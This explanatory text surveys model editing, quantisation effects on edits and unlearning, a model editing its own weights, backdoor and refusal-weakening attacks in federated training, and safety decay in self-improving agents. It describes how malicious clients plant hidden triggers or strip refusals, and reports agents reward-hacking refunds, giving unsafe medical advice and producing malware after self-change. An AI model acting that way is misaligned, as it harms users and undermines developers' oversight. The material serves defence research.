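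The edit is called "rank-one" because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, the developer can store the edit as 2,000 numbers and subtract it later to restore W, apart from small rounding errors. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one pattern can help identify the edited layer if nobody kept a record.

### Rephrasings, neighbours and consequences

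An edit that changes the Space Needle's location in a model should also work when someone asks where to go to see it, and the model should still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. Meng and colleagues tested both requirements with 7,500 deliberately false facts in GPT-2 XL. They counted an edit as successful if the model then assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one.

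| Share of tests | Before editing | Fine-tuning one layer | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer preferred, original wording | 22.2% | 100% | 100% |
| False answer preferred, rephrased | 24.7% | 87.9% | 96.4% |
| True answer preferred for similar subjects | 78.1% | 40.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the false fact but spread it to similar subjects, while ROME mostly kept it where it belonged.

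The consequences of a fact are harder to edit. ROME stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. When Meng and colleagues changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model's output consistently described him as a medical man but also credited him with inventing the first vaccine. A robot whose return limit was edited to 14 days might likewise give the limit correctly but miscalculate the last date for returning a parcel.

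Meng and colleagues did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which a robot needs as much as facts about landmarks. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editing methods to moral judgements, taking the key from the last word of the phrase describing an action. Its main experiments still use GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

### Success rates under realistic tests

Papers on later editing methods reported success rates of about 96 per cent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods by editing in the correct answers to questions a model had got wrong, then asking the questions again. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate was 38.5 per cent, and ROME's was 58.5 per cent.

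Most of the gap came from how earlier studies tested their edits. A common procedure, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct previous words at each step. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert", the test counts one word as wrong, supplies "Wilhelm" and checks whether "Conrad" comes next. The model can then score two out of three, even though a user would get an answer beginning with "Albert".

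Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 100% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Another AI model marks the answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 75.1% |
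| The answer runs to a natural stop | 55.6% | 52.8% |

The last change made the largest difference, because the earlier tests cut answers off at the length of the correct one. Asked about April Fools' Day, one edited model correctly answered "April 1st" but then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". The exact figure depends on the set-up. ROME scored higher, at 69.1 per cent, in the main experiment, which used all the questions this model had got wrong, but about three in ten corrections still failed.

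### Damage from repeated edits

These tests restored the original model after each edit. A developer who corrects a deployed model would usually keep the earlier edits and add new ones. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1 per cent on each of three models, and its score on unrelated questions fell below 3 per cent.

Fine-tuning kept 23 to 53 per cent of its corrections but ruined most unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores corrections in an added module, left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2 per cent of its corrections worked.

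One reason is that side effects accumulate. In the small example, one edit moved the value for the key (0.5, 1) from 4 to 5.5. The next edit starts from the altered weights and may move it again. After hundreds of edits, few keys still produce their original values. New edits also damage earlier ones. Yang and colleagues made five batches of 20 edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write many facts at once. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate fell sharply as they added the others.

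### AlphaEdit's protection for other facts

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) limits the damage from editing by allowing only edits that leave a set of protected facts unchanged. Gradient projection uses the same idea to help models learn new tasks without losing old ones.

They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that these keys do not use, called the null space. The edit Δ may change W only in those directions, so for every protected key k₀:

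Δ × k₀ = 0, and therefore (W + Δ) × k₀ = W × k₀

Suppose (0.5, 1) is a protected key. The earlier edit of (3, 0) changed this key's value by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. An edit of (3, −1.5) still raises the value for the key (1, 0) by 3, but leaves the protected value unchanged, because 3 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 1 = 0. W becomes (5, 1.5), which gives the new value of 5 for the edited key and the old value of 4 for the protected one. AlphaEdit also penalises changes that would disturb earlier edits.

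Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The first three rows use the set of false facts created by Meng and colleagues, and the last row uses a separate set of questions.

| Measure | Before editing | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer preferred | 7.9% | 64.4% | 65.7% | 98.9% |
| False answer preferred, rephrased | 10.6% | 61.4% | 64.7% | 94.2% |
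| Similar subjects unaffected | 89.5% | 49.4% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| Edited questions answered correctly | 37.0% | 2.0% | 34.6% | 94.5% |

After 2,000 edits with ROME, the model gave fewer of the edited answers than it had before any editing. AlphaEdit prevented that collapse, but the model's score on similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. AlphaEdit's protection is only approximate. Real keys leave few directions completely unused, so the method also treats rarely used ones as free to change, and the 100,000 facts it uses to find these directions can't represent everything the model has learned.

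On GPT-J, an older model, MEMIT reached 98.6 per cent on the first measure after 2,000 edits, so AlphaEdit had little room to improve on it. Preferring one answer over another is also easier than giving the right answer and stopping there. Yang and colleagues did not include AlphaEdit among their six methods, so their results don't show how it would do on the harder test.

### When compression removes an edit

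Rounding can erase an edit just as it erases small training steps. Developers often store a model's weights in fewer bits before installing it on an edge device, which is called quantisation. The simplest method rounds to multiples of a fixed step:

step = largest weight ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.16, the step at 4 bits is 0.16 ÷ 8 = 0.02. An edit that raises a weight from 0.100 to 0.105 is then lost in rounding, because 0.105 ÷ 0.02 = 5.25, which rounds to 5, and the device stores 5 × 0.02 = 0.100.

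The edit might move another weight from 0.108 to 0.113. The original value rounds to 0.10 and the edited value to 0.12, so the weight changes by four times the intended amount. If the weights are spread evenly between the steps, about three in four don't change after rounding and one in four changes too much. The average change is then about right, but the edit depends on the exact pattern of changes across many weights. At 8 bits the step would be 0.00125, and the edit of 0.005 would be preserved as four whole steps.

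Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular content, such as private data or the text of the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning methods protect a model's other abilities by changing its weights very little, typically with learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. After rounding, many weights are the same as they would have been without unlearning.

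With unlearning methods that also protected other abilities, full-precision models retained an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge meant to be removed. After compression to 4 bits, they retained 83 per cent. In one test with the Harry Potter novels, the figure rose from 13 to 89 per cent. A developer who tested only the full-precision model could approve it and then ship a compressed version that retained most of the novels' content.

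To fix this, Zhang and colleagues make larger changes, but only in the parts of the model most closely linked to the unwanted content. They report that the results depend heavily on the settings and that the model can become unstable. With a ROME edit, the developer could instead store the correction separately and add its effect while the model runs, as with an adapter. At 16 bits each, the 2,000 numbers in the earlier example would take up only 4 kilobytes. Rules and prompts aren't stored in the weights, so compression can't erase them, though a compressed model may follow a prompt less reliably. In every case, the developer needs to test the compressed version, then release it in stages like any other update.

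### A model that edits its own weights

In the ROME and AlphaEdit experiments, researchers chose what to change. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that a language model could make these choices itself. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice maths problems. It could write Python code to change almost any weight and run itself up to 20 times to test the results, but it could not compute gradients. People set up each session and gave the model its task.

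In the main series of eight sessions, the researchers' software kept 300 practice problems hidden from the model. Before the model could submit an edit, the software compared the edited and original versions on 256 of these problems. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. In three sessions, it ended without an edit because everything it tried had failed its own tests. In two others, it withdrew its edit after the comparison. It submitted edits in the remaining three, and the researchers tested these on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each.

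| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Reversed one direction in the last layer's output and made it four times as large | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the same timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The best edit, in session 8, raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The gains in sessions 2 and 8 were far too large to be due to chance. The check could reject useless edits but could not rank the useful ones. It gave the session 8 edit the same score as the session 1 edit, which had almost no effect.

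Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. That was partly luck, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one without any comparison. If session 1 had come last, its edit would have replaced the best one and accuracy would have fallen to 57.8 per cent.

The edits probably didn't teach the model any new maths. The model often failed because it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit cut the share of answers that reached the limit from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent, a drop about as large as the gain in accuracy. The 490 problems came from the same collection as the practice problems, so they don't show whether the edit affected conversation, coding or safety.

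In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced eight rows of one weight table in a copy of the model with noise, and the copy then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model found the faulty table and limited its extreme values, but it also limited those in 19 healthy tables. The copy then solved 33.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. Changing only the faulty table would have raised this to 55.0 per cent, so the unnecessary changes undid much of the repair. A developer who had a clean checkpoint could restore it and would not need this method.

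Fan and colleagues suggest that a robot could rewrite its weights between tasks, or that a larger model could edit the small one on board. Their results give little support for the first idea on today's small devices. Even at 4 bits per weight, the 27-billion-weight model would take 13.5 GB, more than all the memory in an iPhone 17 Pro. The smaller versions failed to edit themselves successfully. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, and the 4-billion version broke itself and then withdrew its changes. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Its session had no check on held-out problems, but a check may not have been enough, because the model would still have made the final decision. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety as well as performance, and approve it before use.

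## Harmful updates from participants in federated training

In each round of federated training, thousands of devices that don't belong to the developer send changes to the shared model, and the server receives these changes only as numbers. Anyone who controls a few of the devices can send changes meant to damage the model. When developers edit a model's weights themselves, they can test the edit before accepting it.

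General sabotage makes the model worse for everybody. For example, a keyboard might suggest the wrong word more often. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. The keyboard might complete one particular sentence with a brand name. An attacker can also weaken a language model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal severe sabotage, but the developer may miss a loss of a few points because they don't know how accurate the model would otherwise have been. These tests rarely reveal a hidden trigger, since the testers don't know which input to try.

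### How far one client can move the average

Suppose 1,000 equally weighted clients take part in a round and clipping limits the size of each client's change to 1. One client can then move the average by at most 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001. Without clipping, a malicious client could send a change of size 1,000 and move the average by 1. The 999 honest clients could together move it by at most 0.999 if each of their changes had a size of 1 or less.

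Weighting clients equally also matters, because a malicious client can exaggerate how many examples it has, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*.

A limit of 0.001 per client protects the model only if the attacker has few clients and they rarely take part. The figures in the table apply when the server picks 1,000 clients at random from a million in each round.

| Malicious clients | Average number in a round | Largest average push per round | Largest expected push over 1,000 rounds |
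|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 100 (0.01%) | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 50,000 (5%) | 50 | 0.05 | 50 |

The last column assumes that every malicious change points the same way and that honest clients never reverse it. This assumption is unlikely to hold for general sabotage, because honest training corrects a model that has become worse at ordinary tasks. It is more plausible for a hidden trigger, since few honest clients have examples that contradict the trigger. But *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a trigger from a single client may fade as the model forgets it, whereas malicious clients that return over several rounds can gradually embed it.

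Clipping limits each client's influence, but one person may run many fake clients that pose as separate phones. The server therefore needs evidence that each client is a real device running the genuine app, and it must limit how often each device can take part.

### Early experiments with hidden triggers

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single malicious client could plant a backdoor in the shared model when the server simply averaged the clients' changes. In one experiment, 100 clients trained a model to recognise small pictures, with 10 taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. After one malicious client took part in one round, the model did so almost every time. The effect weakened gradually over later rounds, while accuracy on other pictures stayed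 the same.

Another experiment trained a next-word model on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users taking part in each round. Eight malicious clients, or 0.01 per cent of the users, were enough to make the model finish a chosen sentence with the attacker's word half the time.

These attacks relied on a malicious client sending a change large enough to outweigh everyone else's. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added clipping and noise to rounds of 1,000 clients, the attack worked only if at least 50 of the clients (5 per cent) were malicious. Five of their ten trigger sentences needed changes larger than the clipping limit in one of these tests. Stricter clipping and more noise could stop the attack, but also made the model much less accurate at ordinary prediction.

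### The dispute over production conditions

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that researchers had greatly exaggerated the danger to real products. In some studies, the attacker controlled 25 per cent of the clients, which for Gboard would mean about 250 million phones.

They considered 0.1 per cent a realistic maximum for an attacker who can only alter the data on a device, and 0.01 per cent for one who has broken into the device and can send any change. They tested general sabotage on three tasks, with between 1,000 and 34,000 clients. The table gives the accuracy they measured when the server used plain averaging without clipping.

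| Task | No attack | Altered data on 0.1% of clients | Altered changes from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small pictures | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of 9 or 10 points would be serious for a product. The paper's results section gives different losses for handwriting, about 5 points from altered data and 2 from altered updates, without explaining the difference. With clipping, however, every loss at these shares was about 1 point or less. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 per cent of clients sending altered updates, clipping kept the loss below 5 points.

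Without clipping, part of the protection came from the small rounds of 25 to 50 clients. If 0.01 per cent of clients are malicious, only about one in 200 rounds of 50 clients includes a malicious one. Google's later rounds had at least 6,500 phones, so nearly half would include at least one malicious phone. In rounds that large, the keyboard depends much more on clipping, which limits each phone's contribution to one 6,500th of the average.

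Shejwalkar and colleagues did not study hidden triggers and assumed that the company already blocks false accounts, so their results don't refute the 2018 experiments. But their estimates suggest that the attack on a clipped model would be difficult. If 0.1 per cent of clients are malicious, a round of 1,000 clients contains one malicious client on average, far short of 50.

A small population is easier to infiltrate. With the 830,000 phones available for Gboard's Portuguese model in Portugal, an attacker would need about 41,500 to supply 5 per cent of the updates in an average round. At the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume, the hardware would cost about $1 million, not including the cost of breaking into the phones and keeping the attack running. False clients could be much cheaper if the server's device checks failed.

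More recent work supports part of their criticism. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects to tests that put a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, about 70 would have to be malicious for at least four to appear in 99 per cent of rounds. The chance that it picks one particular client in all of five given rounds is 1 in 100,000.

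Chen and colleagues repeated well-known attacks, including sabotage and hidden triggers, with random selection and devices of different speeds. The results varied much more between datasets and from round to round. Several attacks stopped working or clearly damaged the model's ordinary performance, which would make them easier to notice. An unstable attack can still do harm if the developer releases a checkpoint from a round in which it worked.

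Dao and colleagues found errors in the code behind some published results. In one attack, the code allowed pixel values that no real picture could have, and correcting this made the attack much less effective. Another study trained and tested its hidden trigger on the same data. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues assumes an attacker controls 10 per cent of all clients. This is useful for comparing defences, but it is far above what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

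The evidence supports Shejwalkar and colleagues' position on general sabotage of a large phone keyboard system that uses clipping and blocks false clients. The support is weaker for hidden triggers, and developers shouldn't assume that the position holds for other systems. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 11 listed no defence against harmful updates.

### Median, trimming and similarity checks

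Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme changes. Suppose five clients change one weight by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and −1.00:

- The average is −0.172, so the last client outweighs the other four.
- The median, or middle value, is 0.03.
- A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which also gives 0.03.

Other methods compare whole updates. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. FoolsGold instead gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, because one attacker may control them all.

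None of these rules can reliably distinguish malicious clients from unusual but honest ones from their updates alone. In the earlier rover example, plain averaging reduced one rover's change of 0.60 to a change of 0.02 in the shared weight, but the median and the trimmed mean would both leave that weight unchanged. A phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect could lose its influence in the same way, and FoolsGold could penalise honest people who write alike.

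Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the cost in accuracy for 1,000 clients with different mixes of pictures.

| How the server combines changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Average with clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. With no attacker, using the median cut the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' next-word model from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent. Even a trimmed mean that keeps the same overall accuracy could make the model worse for a small group of users. Krum also made the hidden-trigger attack easier, because it can select a malicious update and use it alone. It also has to compare every pair of clients, so a round of 6,500 phones requires about 21 million comparisons, each involving millions of numbers.

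*FedSurrogate* (2026) tries to reduce the harm to honest clients flagged by mistake. It replaces only those of a flagged client's layers where hidden triggers tend to concentrate, with the same layers from the most similar trusted client. The client's other layers still contribute to the model, though whatever it learned in the replaced layers may be lost.

### Weakened refusals in language models

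Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested attacks on a model's refusals with ten clients, three of them malicious. The clients trained adapters for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, over 100 rounds. Honest clients trained on ordinary conversations, while malicious ones trained on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The server chose three clients per round, so about 71 per cent of rounds included at least one malicious client. Each malicious client chosen supplied a third of that round's average.

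The table shows what share of answers to harmful requests another AI model judged safe. The two columns use different collections of honest conversations.

| Training | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 66.2% | 43.3% |
| Attack, plain averaging | 26.0% | 12.3% |
| Attack, median | 23.9% | 10.6% |
| Attack, Krum | 27.9% | 9.4% |
| Attack, then safety training by the server | 84.2% | 82.1% |

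On LMSYS-Chat, the attacked model's helpfulness score hardly changed, from 4.19 to 4.14, so a developer who tested only helpfulness would have missed the damage. The attack worked about as well with 50 and 100 clients when 30 per cent of them were malicious.

Six existing defences did little to help. Ye and colleagues explain that honest clients teach the model to answer questions fully and malicious clients teach it to do the same for harmful questions, so their weight changes look alike. In one test, the Krum defence gave two honest clients no influence. The paper's summary says the defences improved safety by at most 4 points, but in its tables one of them raised a simpler, rule-based score by 15 points, from 30.6 to 45.6 per cent, which still left most of the damage in place.

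The successful defence repaired the combined adapter after the last round, without trying to identify the attackers. The server trained the adapter for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples written by another language model. Some were safe responses to harmful requests and others were helpful answers to normal ones. Examples from an existing dataset worked less well, with safety scores of 44.2 and 17.5 per cent. This kind of repair works when the developer knows which behaviour to restore. It would be less reliable against a hidden trigger, because the developer wouldn't know which examples to include.

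Assuming that three clients in ten are malicious is very different from assuming that 0.01 per cent of phones are. The first assumption could fit a small group of companies or hospitals, though Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks in such groups unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But each member has so much influence that a single dishonest or hacked one could matter. Even without an attacker, later training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals.

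### Safe-FCL's defence against changing attacks

A detector trained to recognise one kind of malicious update may miss other kinds that appear later. *Safe-FCL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) studied this with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights. Ten clients trained adapters on four topics in turn: physical safety, privacy, deception and digital security. Each topic lasted 100 rounds, with three clients in each round. Three of the ten were malicious throughout, and their harmful training data changed with the topic.

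Before each topic, Safe-FCL trains a detector on labelled examples of honest and malicious adapter changes. It uses gradient projection to preserve what the detector learned on earlier topics. During the rounds, the detector stays fixed and checks several steps of each client's training. The client's safety score is

score = (1 − share of steps that look suspicious)^η

where η sets how harshly the server treats suspicion. If η is 1 and nine steps out of ten look suspicious, the score is 0.1. The server then multiplies each client's number of examples by its score to set its share of the average. With equal amounts of data and scores of 1, 1 and 0.1, the suspicious client's share falls from 33 per cent to 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or 4.8 per cent.

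The server also compares each part of the adapter with what trusted clients have sent before, and keeps only a fraction of any change that is both suspicious and unusual:

fraction kept = e^(−λ × (1 − score) × deviation)

With λ at 1 and a deviation of 2, the suspicious client keeps e^(−1.8), or 17 per cent, of its remaining influence on that part, so its weight in the average falls to about 0.8 per cent. A client with a score of 1 keeps its full change, however unusual it is. Honest clients with unusual data therefore fare better than under Krum, as long as the detector classifies them as honest. If the average score in a round is too low, the server skips the round.

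Ma and colleagues compared Safe-FCL with plain averaging, with FLAME and LASA, which filter suspicious changes, and with three versions of Safe-FedLLM, an earlier system that also uses a detector. Each score is the average share of safe answers across all topics learned so far.

| Method | AI judge, after three topics | AI judge, after four | Rule-based check, after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 42.9% | 52.6% | 53.8% |
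| LASA | 46.4% | 55.7% | 57.6% |
| FLAME | 48.9% | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Safe-FedLLM (Client) | 47.5% | 74.9% | 74.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM (Step) | 53.1% | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| Safe-FedLLM (Shadow) | 83.4% | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| Safe-FCL | 87.6% | 96.0% | 92.5% |

Safe-FCL did much better than plain averaging, but its final lead over the best version of Safe-FedLLM was only 0.6 points with the AI judge and 0.4 points with the rule-based check. The scores are consistent with 429 harmful test questions per topic, so the 0.4-point lead would be about seven answers out of 1,716. The lead was larger after three topics, and also when the topics came in a different order, at 1.0 and 2.4 points.

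Safe-FCL's new features made little difference to the final scores. Without the protection for the detector's earlier knowledge, the model scored 95.7 and 91.8 per cent. Without the separate checks on parts of the adapter, it scored 95.6 and 92.8 per cent, so the rule-based score was slightly better. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a trained detector, which Safe-FedLLM already had.

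The detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time across the four topics, compared with 92.5 per cent for the best alternative. However, its accuracy on earlier topics fell by an average of 6.5 points, a larger drop than for any version of Safe-FedLLM. With the other order of topics, its accuracy on earlier ones hardly fell. It also identified 96.6 per cent of updates correctly on a fifth topic without further training, which suggests that it can recognise the same kind of attack on a new topic.

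Labelled examples of malicious updates would be harder to obtain on a real server, especially for a new kind of attack. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the detector or coordinate with each other. They also measured only safety, so their results don't show how much useful learning the system discards. Their honest clients' data included refusals of harmful requests, so when the system reduced the malicious clients' influence, the remaining clients were actively training the model to refuse.

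### Inspecting updates without reading them

Safe-FCL, Krum and the median need information about individual clients' changes, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server then can't detect a malicious change or trace it to the client that sent it. Clipping also becomes harder to enforce, because the server can't check that a modified phone has clipped its change.

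Leaving out secure aggregation makes it possible to inspect each participant's update, but it also puts privacy at risk, because researchers have recovered what users typed from such updates. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described combining inspection with secure aggregation, both securely and efficiently, as a difficult open problem.

One proposal is for each phone to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden change is within the clipping limit. The server can check the proof without learning the change. This would restore the limit of 0.001 in the earlier example, but it wouldn't show whether a small change was harmful. Producing the proof also takes extra computation on the phone.

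Another defence is to add up changes in small groups and compare the groups' totals. In a group of 300 phones, one clipped change moves the average by at most 0.0033, which the server could easily mistake for normal variation. Smaller groups would make a harmful change easier to spot but give each phone less privacy.

Trusted hardware offers a third way, because a program running inside it can inspect each client's changes and release only the combined result. Google's 2026 system for Gboard also computes the weight changes there, so a modified phone can send false text but can't send an arbitrary weight change or avoid clipping. In most of Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests, altered data did less damage than arbitrary weight changes, even when it came from ten times as many malicious clients. False clients could still upload invented text, which Google's engineers couldn't read, so the system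 would need to check that each upload came from a real phone.

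## How later learning can weaken safety training

Malicious clients in federated training weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmful examples. A model can also lose refusals when nobody is attacking it and the new examples are all harmless. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of its skills, and anything it learns later can undo part of that refusal training.

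Weakened safety training matters more as agents begin to change themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, with little or no human input into what they learn.

### Why harmless training can reduce refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless examples could make it refuse fewer harmful requests. A model with two weights shows one way this can happen. Suppose it gives each request a score and answers with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), where

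score = a + r × harm

Harm is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for any other. The weight a is the model's general readiness to answer, and r holds it back when a request is harmful. After safety training, a is 1 and r is −3:

- harmless request: score 1, answered 73 per cent of the time
- harmful request: score 1 − 3 = −2, answered 12 per cent of the time

A company then trains the model on thousands of harmless programming tasks that reward complete answers, which raises a to 3.5. The gradient for r is always zero, because harm is 0 in every example.

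- harmless request: score 3.5, answered 97 per cent of the time
- harmful request: score 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, answered 62 per cent of the time

The weight that produced the refusals is unchanged, but it no longer outweighs the other one. In a real network, skills and refusals share many weights, so later training can also overwrite refusals directly, as it does any other old skill. Replay and the other remedies for forgetting can help if the developer applies them to refusals too.

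Narrow training can also have broader effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that a general tendency towards harmful behaviour makes insecure code more likely, so training on such code strengthens that tendency too. A coding assistant like Composer may sometimes be rewarded for code that contains a security hole. But the study used deliberately chosen examples, so it doesn't show that a few bad edits among millions of good ones would have the same effect.

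### Four ways an agent can change itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens when nobody chooses the examples. They use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent improves itself and causes harm its developers did not intend. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it follows to complete a task).

| What changed | System tested | Safety measure | Before or without the change | After |
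|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, AgentGen and SEAgent | Several safety benchmarks | Safer | Less safe |
| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | Malicious coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Seven models using AgentNet's memory | Choices that harmed the user or the business | 0% | 71.8% on average |
| Tools | Eight models that made and reused tools | Unsafe handling of a second task | No comparison | 65.5% on average |
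| Tools | Six models offered code from the internet | Malicious projects refused | No comparison | 7.3% at best |
| Workflow | AFlow, which redesigns workflows | Malicious coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Only the first row involves new weights. In all the others the model was frozen, so the behaviour changed because of stored text or code. The two tool tests measure how often agents fail, with no earlier state to compare against, so they don't show that the agents became less safe over time.

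### Changed weights

Absolute-Zero trains a language model on programming problems that the model sets itself, and checks the solutions by running the code. Shao and colleagues tested versions with 7 and 14 billion weights. AgentGen invents simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains a model with 70 billion weights on them. All of these models were less safe after training than before.

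In a separate run, the researchers trained two Absolute-Zero models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Safety declined gradually throughout. The self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so this decline resembles the two-weight example more than an attack.

SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, concentrates its training on steps where it recently failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

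Shao and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version. This comparison shows that the training made the models less safe, but not whether letting them choose their own tasks reduced safety more than ordinary fine-tuning would have. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started as base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants and so have few trained refusals to lose. AgentGen and SEAgent are better evidence about products because both started from models that had already had that training.

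### Changed memory

SE-Agent writes down strategies from past attempts at a task and reads them before new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights were frozen, and had it fix real software bugs for three rounds. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 with an empty memory and 87 with the strategies it had saved in its context. Successful attacks rose from one to 33, and the other 40 responses with saved strategies were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

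This is a large effect for notes about fixing bugs. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so it can't show whether something in the strategies weakened the refusals or whether any programming advice of that length would have done so. In either case, the developer can undo this by deleting the notes, after which the agent again refuses nearly everything.

The second memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave a model a short history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, after seeing a history in which reassurance had gone well, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the histories, none of the seven models made an unsafe choice. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the average of 71.8 per cent shows how easily a misleading history can sway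 a model, but not how often a deployed agent would build up such a history.

A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations suggests how this could happen. The agent behaved steadily until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned that refunds lead to high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. This is reward hacking, like Composer's broken tool calls, but it happened without any training. A weekly test that would catch the gradual decline seen in the retrained models could easily come too late for a collapse this sudden.

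### New tools and new workflows

Agents can write small programs for one job and reuse them in later ones. In one test, an agent had to unpack an ordinary archive file and then one that might contain a path designed to overwrite system files. A program that was adequate for the first archive could be dangerous when used on the second. Across eight models and 25 such pairs of tasks, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. The paper's introduction gives over 76 per cent, but that was the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o.

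In the workflow experiment, safety weakened without any bad code. AFlow started with a single step in which a model wrote an answer, then searched over 20 iterations for workflows that solved more programming problems. The best workflow it found asked the same model for three answers, then combined them or chose between them. Shao and colleagues found that this last step favored more detailed answers, which gives working malware an advantage over a refusal.

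A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the model refuses 36.3 per cent of the time, the three attempts are independent, and the last step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363 ≈ 4.8 per cent

The measured rate was 5.6 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because attempts at the same request aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a system can lose most of its refusals while the refusal rate of the model inside it stays the same.

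### How much the tested remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a remedy for each route. For weights, they added a short phase of safety training after the self-training. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. For workflows, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the last step. For tools, they told agents to judge whether a project was safe before turning it into a tool.

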